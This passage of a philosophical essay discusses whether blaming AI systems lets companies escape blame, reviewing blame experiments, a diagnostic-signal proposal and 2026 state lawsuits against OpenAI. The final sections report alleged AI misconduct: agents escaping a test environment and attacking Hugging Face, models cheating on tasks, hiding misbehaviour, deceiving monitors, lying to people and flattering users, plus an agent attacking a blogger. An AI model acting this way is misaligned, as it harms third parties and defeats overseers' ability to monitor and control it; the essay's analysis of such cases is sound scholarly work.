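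Wasserziehr also suspects that people let companies off because they see machines as human. The experiment gives little support to this idea. Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan, or could feel pain and pleasure, assigned the AI at most slightly more fault than the others did.

### Whether blame runs out

The escape objection seems to assume that people have a limited amount of blame, so that blaming the machine more means blaming its makers less. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test this assumption because their participants' percentages had to add up to 100.

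Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, come closer to this question. Their three studies, with 628 participants, described harms in driving, medicine and war to which a person and a machine had each contributed independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the person or the machine. In the third study, blaming one of them more meant blaming the other less.

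This partly supports the objection, but the person in these stories worked alongside the machine and had not built or deployed it. When two drivers collide, one driver's recklessness makes the other look better, but a self-driving car's recklessness doesn't obviously do the same for its manufacturer.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) suggests that the reason a machine gives for a decision can make the people behind it look worse. It reports three studies, with 1,153 participants, on AI systems that make decisions about people. When a system gave an openly discriminatory reason, such as someone's race or gender, participants blamed its developers and users more, but didn't blame the system more. How much they blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought machines were suitable things to blame. Those who thought so blamed the system about as much as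 they blamed the people, and participants in general blamed developers and users heavily.

So at least in these studies, blaming the machine didn't seem to let its makers escape blame. But Lima and colleagues tested systems that approve or reject people, not agents that attack strangers on a blog. Such an agent may look much more like an independent wrongdoer, and people may be readier to treat its owner as a bystander.

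### When nobody gets angry

Makers could also escape because people are less angry in the first place. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of what they call an "algorithmic outrage deficit". People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. The researchers had predicted this because people think machines have no motive to be prejudiced.

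The deficit helped companies. Participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable if its algorithm had discriminated than if a person had. Bigman and colleagues worry that this could weaken collective action against discrimination. (The companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality.)

The company benefits because people see the algorithm as incapable of prejudice, not because they denounce it, which is nearly the reverse of what the escape objection describes. It may be true that a machine can't wrong anybody, but telling people so will protect the company quite well if they conclude that nobody has wronged anybody.

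People may not see machines as free of prejudice. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster about four studies with 1,252 participants, reports that people judged an algorithm to be more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so different practices at rival laboratories are unlikely to explain the conflict. The poster doesn't report whether participants were also angrier with the algorithm, or with the company that used it.

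### From blame on a questionnaire to protest

In all these experiments, people read a short story and gave their judgment of it, which is quite different from protesting. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" to mean fault that a court could use to calculate compensation. Lima and colleagues deliberately let participants decide what the word meant. A participant who assigns an AI system 15% of the fault may be challenging what its conduct implies about the victim, as Smith requires, but she may merely think the system was one of the causes.

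Outrage is closer to protest, because angry people usually object to something. Judgments of wrongness are also relevant, since protest needs a wrong to answer. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 participants that Jarvis managed potato fields with a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. The type of agent had no significant overall effect on how wrong participants thought the action was. Their answers depended much more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Talbert also makes knowledge of the harm a condition of blame, so people seem to apply at least part of his test to robots. But the experiment can't show whether they are right that a robot knows such things in the relevant sense.

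The difference between blame and protest matters for the escape objection because protest, unlike fault, isn't divided into shares. If a jury assigns the user another 10% of the fault, someone else must get 10% less. But denouncing a car on Monday doesn't stop a crowd from denouncing its manufacturer on Tuesday. Lima and colleagues mention that people attacked self-driving cars after one had killed a pedestrian. The owners had to deal with the damage, whatever the attackers thought about the cars.

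People's attention is limited, however, and protesting against the car might leave them feeling that they had done enough. A better experiment would let some participants write a complaint about a machine's conduct, then compare how often they and participants who had written nothing went on to demand something from the company.

### Public blame as a signal

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree with Wasserziehr that AI systems can't be responsible, but they don't want institutions to dismiss people who blame AI. Social scientists have usually called such blame scapegoating. Killoran and Park think this made sense when investigators could trace a computer's error to a particular bug. Modern systems are more opaque and look more like agents, so people who blame them are often reacting to something real. Killoran and Park propose treating that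 blame as a "diagnostic signal" of where things went wrong.

They sort complaints into three kinds:

- Ignorance: "I don't know how it works." This points to a lack of transparency.
- Diminished control: "I couldn't change what it decided." This suggests that somebody gave the system too much authority.
- Condemnation: "The system put lives at risk." This suggests that the design or use of the system broke a shared moral norm.

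Each kind of complaint leads investigators back to people, such as designers, the institutions that use a system, or regulators. Killoran and Park's main case is a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by families of dead patients. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew 90% of the algorithm's denials were wrong but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision. A patient angry with the algorithm might have been angry with the wrong thing, but her complaint would still have been a reason to look at how the company used it.

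This signal is only as good as people's tendency to blame machines more when the people behind them contributed to the harm. The evidence for that tendency is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors gave the AI some fault in 40% of verdicts on the leaked manuscript and 37% on the deleted data, two stories written so that the company contributed to the harm. The figures were 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the diet plan, which were written so that it didn't. Killoran and Park would hope for this pattern, though the stories also differed in other ways. But Lima and colleagues found that blame of machines hardly varied with how unfair or harmful a decision was. If that holds more widely, the number of people who blame a system may depend more on their views of machines than on the system itself.

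The proposal is also slightly uncomfortable. Suppose a patient tells her insurer that its algorithm had no right to leave her without care, and the insurer records this as "condemnation" and adjusts its software. It has learnt from her, but it has taken something close to Strawson's objective attitude towards her, treating her as somebody to manage. She wanted it to acknowledge that she deserved better. Killoran and Park do say that blame signals a harm "requiring recognition", so they could ask the insurer to answer her as well, but their proposal works equally well if it never does.

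### The machine as occasion, the people as target

If what the patient wants is an answer from the insurer, perhaps the insurer was the proper target of her protest all along. The algorithm's decision would then be the occasion of the protest, in the way that a collapsed bridge may be the occasion of a protest against the people who neglected it. A protest theorist could build an argument for this on Hieronymi's idea that an unanswered wrong goes on threatening its victim:

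1. If people put a system to use knowing that it may hurt others, and take too little care to prevent this, they imply that those others may be treated this way.
2. If the system does hurt someone and they leave the harm unanswered, they let that implication stand.
3. Protest challenges such an implication, and its proper target is whoever's conduct carries it.
4. So victims can fittingly protest against the people who deployed the system, whether or not the system disregarded anybody.

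The argument is strongest in the case of the tenant whose repair an AI agent put off until April. She couldn't tell whether the reasons in the agent's log were the ones it had acted on. That uncertainty no longer matters if the landlord reads the log and then tells her that the system sets the schedule and she will have to wait. He has then accepted that her being cold is no reason to spend more. Similarly, if a parrot insults every visitor, and its owner finds this funny and keeps the cage by the front door, the visitors can resent the owner without forming any view of the parrot.

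The tenant's protest against the landlord is also rightly directed, as Flanigan requires. The landlord can feel guilty about what he did, so even Macnamara could call the protest blame. Protest theorists and their opponents could therefore agree about the tenant's protest even if they disagree about machines.

Other cases are less favourable. Suppose a company never asked whether its cars would endanger pedestrians. Talbert thinks parents who forget a child in a hot car may not have shown the child any disregard, and the company might likewise plead that it overlooked the danger. That plea would be much weaker if the company had spent years testing its cars and had chosen what to test. But the first premise holds only if there were people who knew about the risk or deliberately avoided finding out.

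The second premise also needs some restriction. Strangers who read about the tenant leave the harm to her unanswered too, and they imply nothing about her by doing so. Silence implies something about her only if it comes from a person who owes her an answer. Schiavi wants every agent to have a publicly named person who authorised what it may do, can stop it at any time and remains answerable for it, and with such a person named, Shambaugh would have known whose silence to resent.

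Sometimes protest may have no human target. If a company took every reasonable precaution, and then apologised, paid for the victim's care and withdrew the system, it has left no claim about her standing for her to protest. Altehenger and Menges had this situation in mind when they said that nobody else may be blameworthy. The victim can still ask whether the machine wronged her, but the argument does not help her answer that question.

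The argument also doesn't describe what everyone who blames a machine is doing. The mock juror who put 65% of the fault on the AI and no separate blame on the company wasn't secretly protesting against the company. If the argument is right, a person who protests only against the machine has often missed the proper target, which is much of what worried Wasserziehr.

### Whom the states accuse

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October 2026 against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust when the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks.

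The states rely on consumer protection law. They argue that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Texas sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Florida had done the same in June.

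California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns a cyberattack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint's figures as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to a hundred defendants whom the state has yet to identify. It accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means interfering with rights that a whole community shares.

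In its complaint, the state refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company had carried it out. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is close to the first premise of the argument about deployment. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27. If that is true, OpenAI left many of the incidents unanswered, at least in public.

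OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a spokesman says that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The reports and safeguards are a partial answer, and if they are adequate, there is less left to protest against. The point about other laboratories is weaker, because although it may show that nobody yet knows how to control such agents, a company that knows this can still decide not to run the test.

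It would be a mistake to read too much into the choice of defendants. The states couldn't have sued the agents, because an AI system isn't a legal person. They also want more than acknowledgment. California is asking for court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. A court could also find that OpenAI deceived consumers without deciding whether it showed them disregard.

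The suits are still useful evidence about the escape objection because they strongly condemn the machines. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks, hide their misbehaviour and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. Other states say that its agents lied to people. These claims are not meant to excuse OpenAI, since the worse the agents' behaviour sounds, the harder it is for the company to explain why it ran them with so little supervision. California's main accusation is the lack of oversight, which the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh offered as an excuse.
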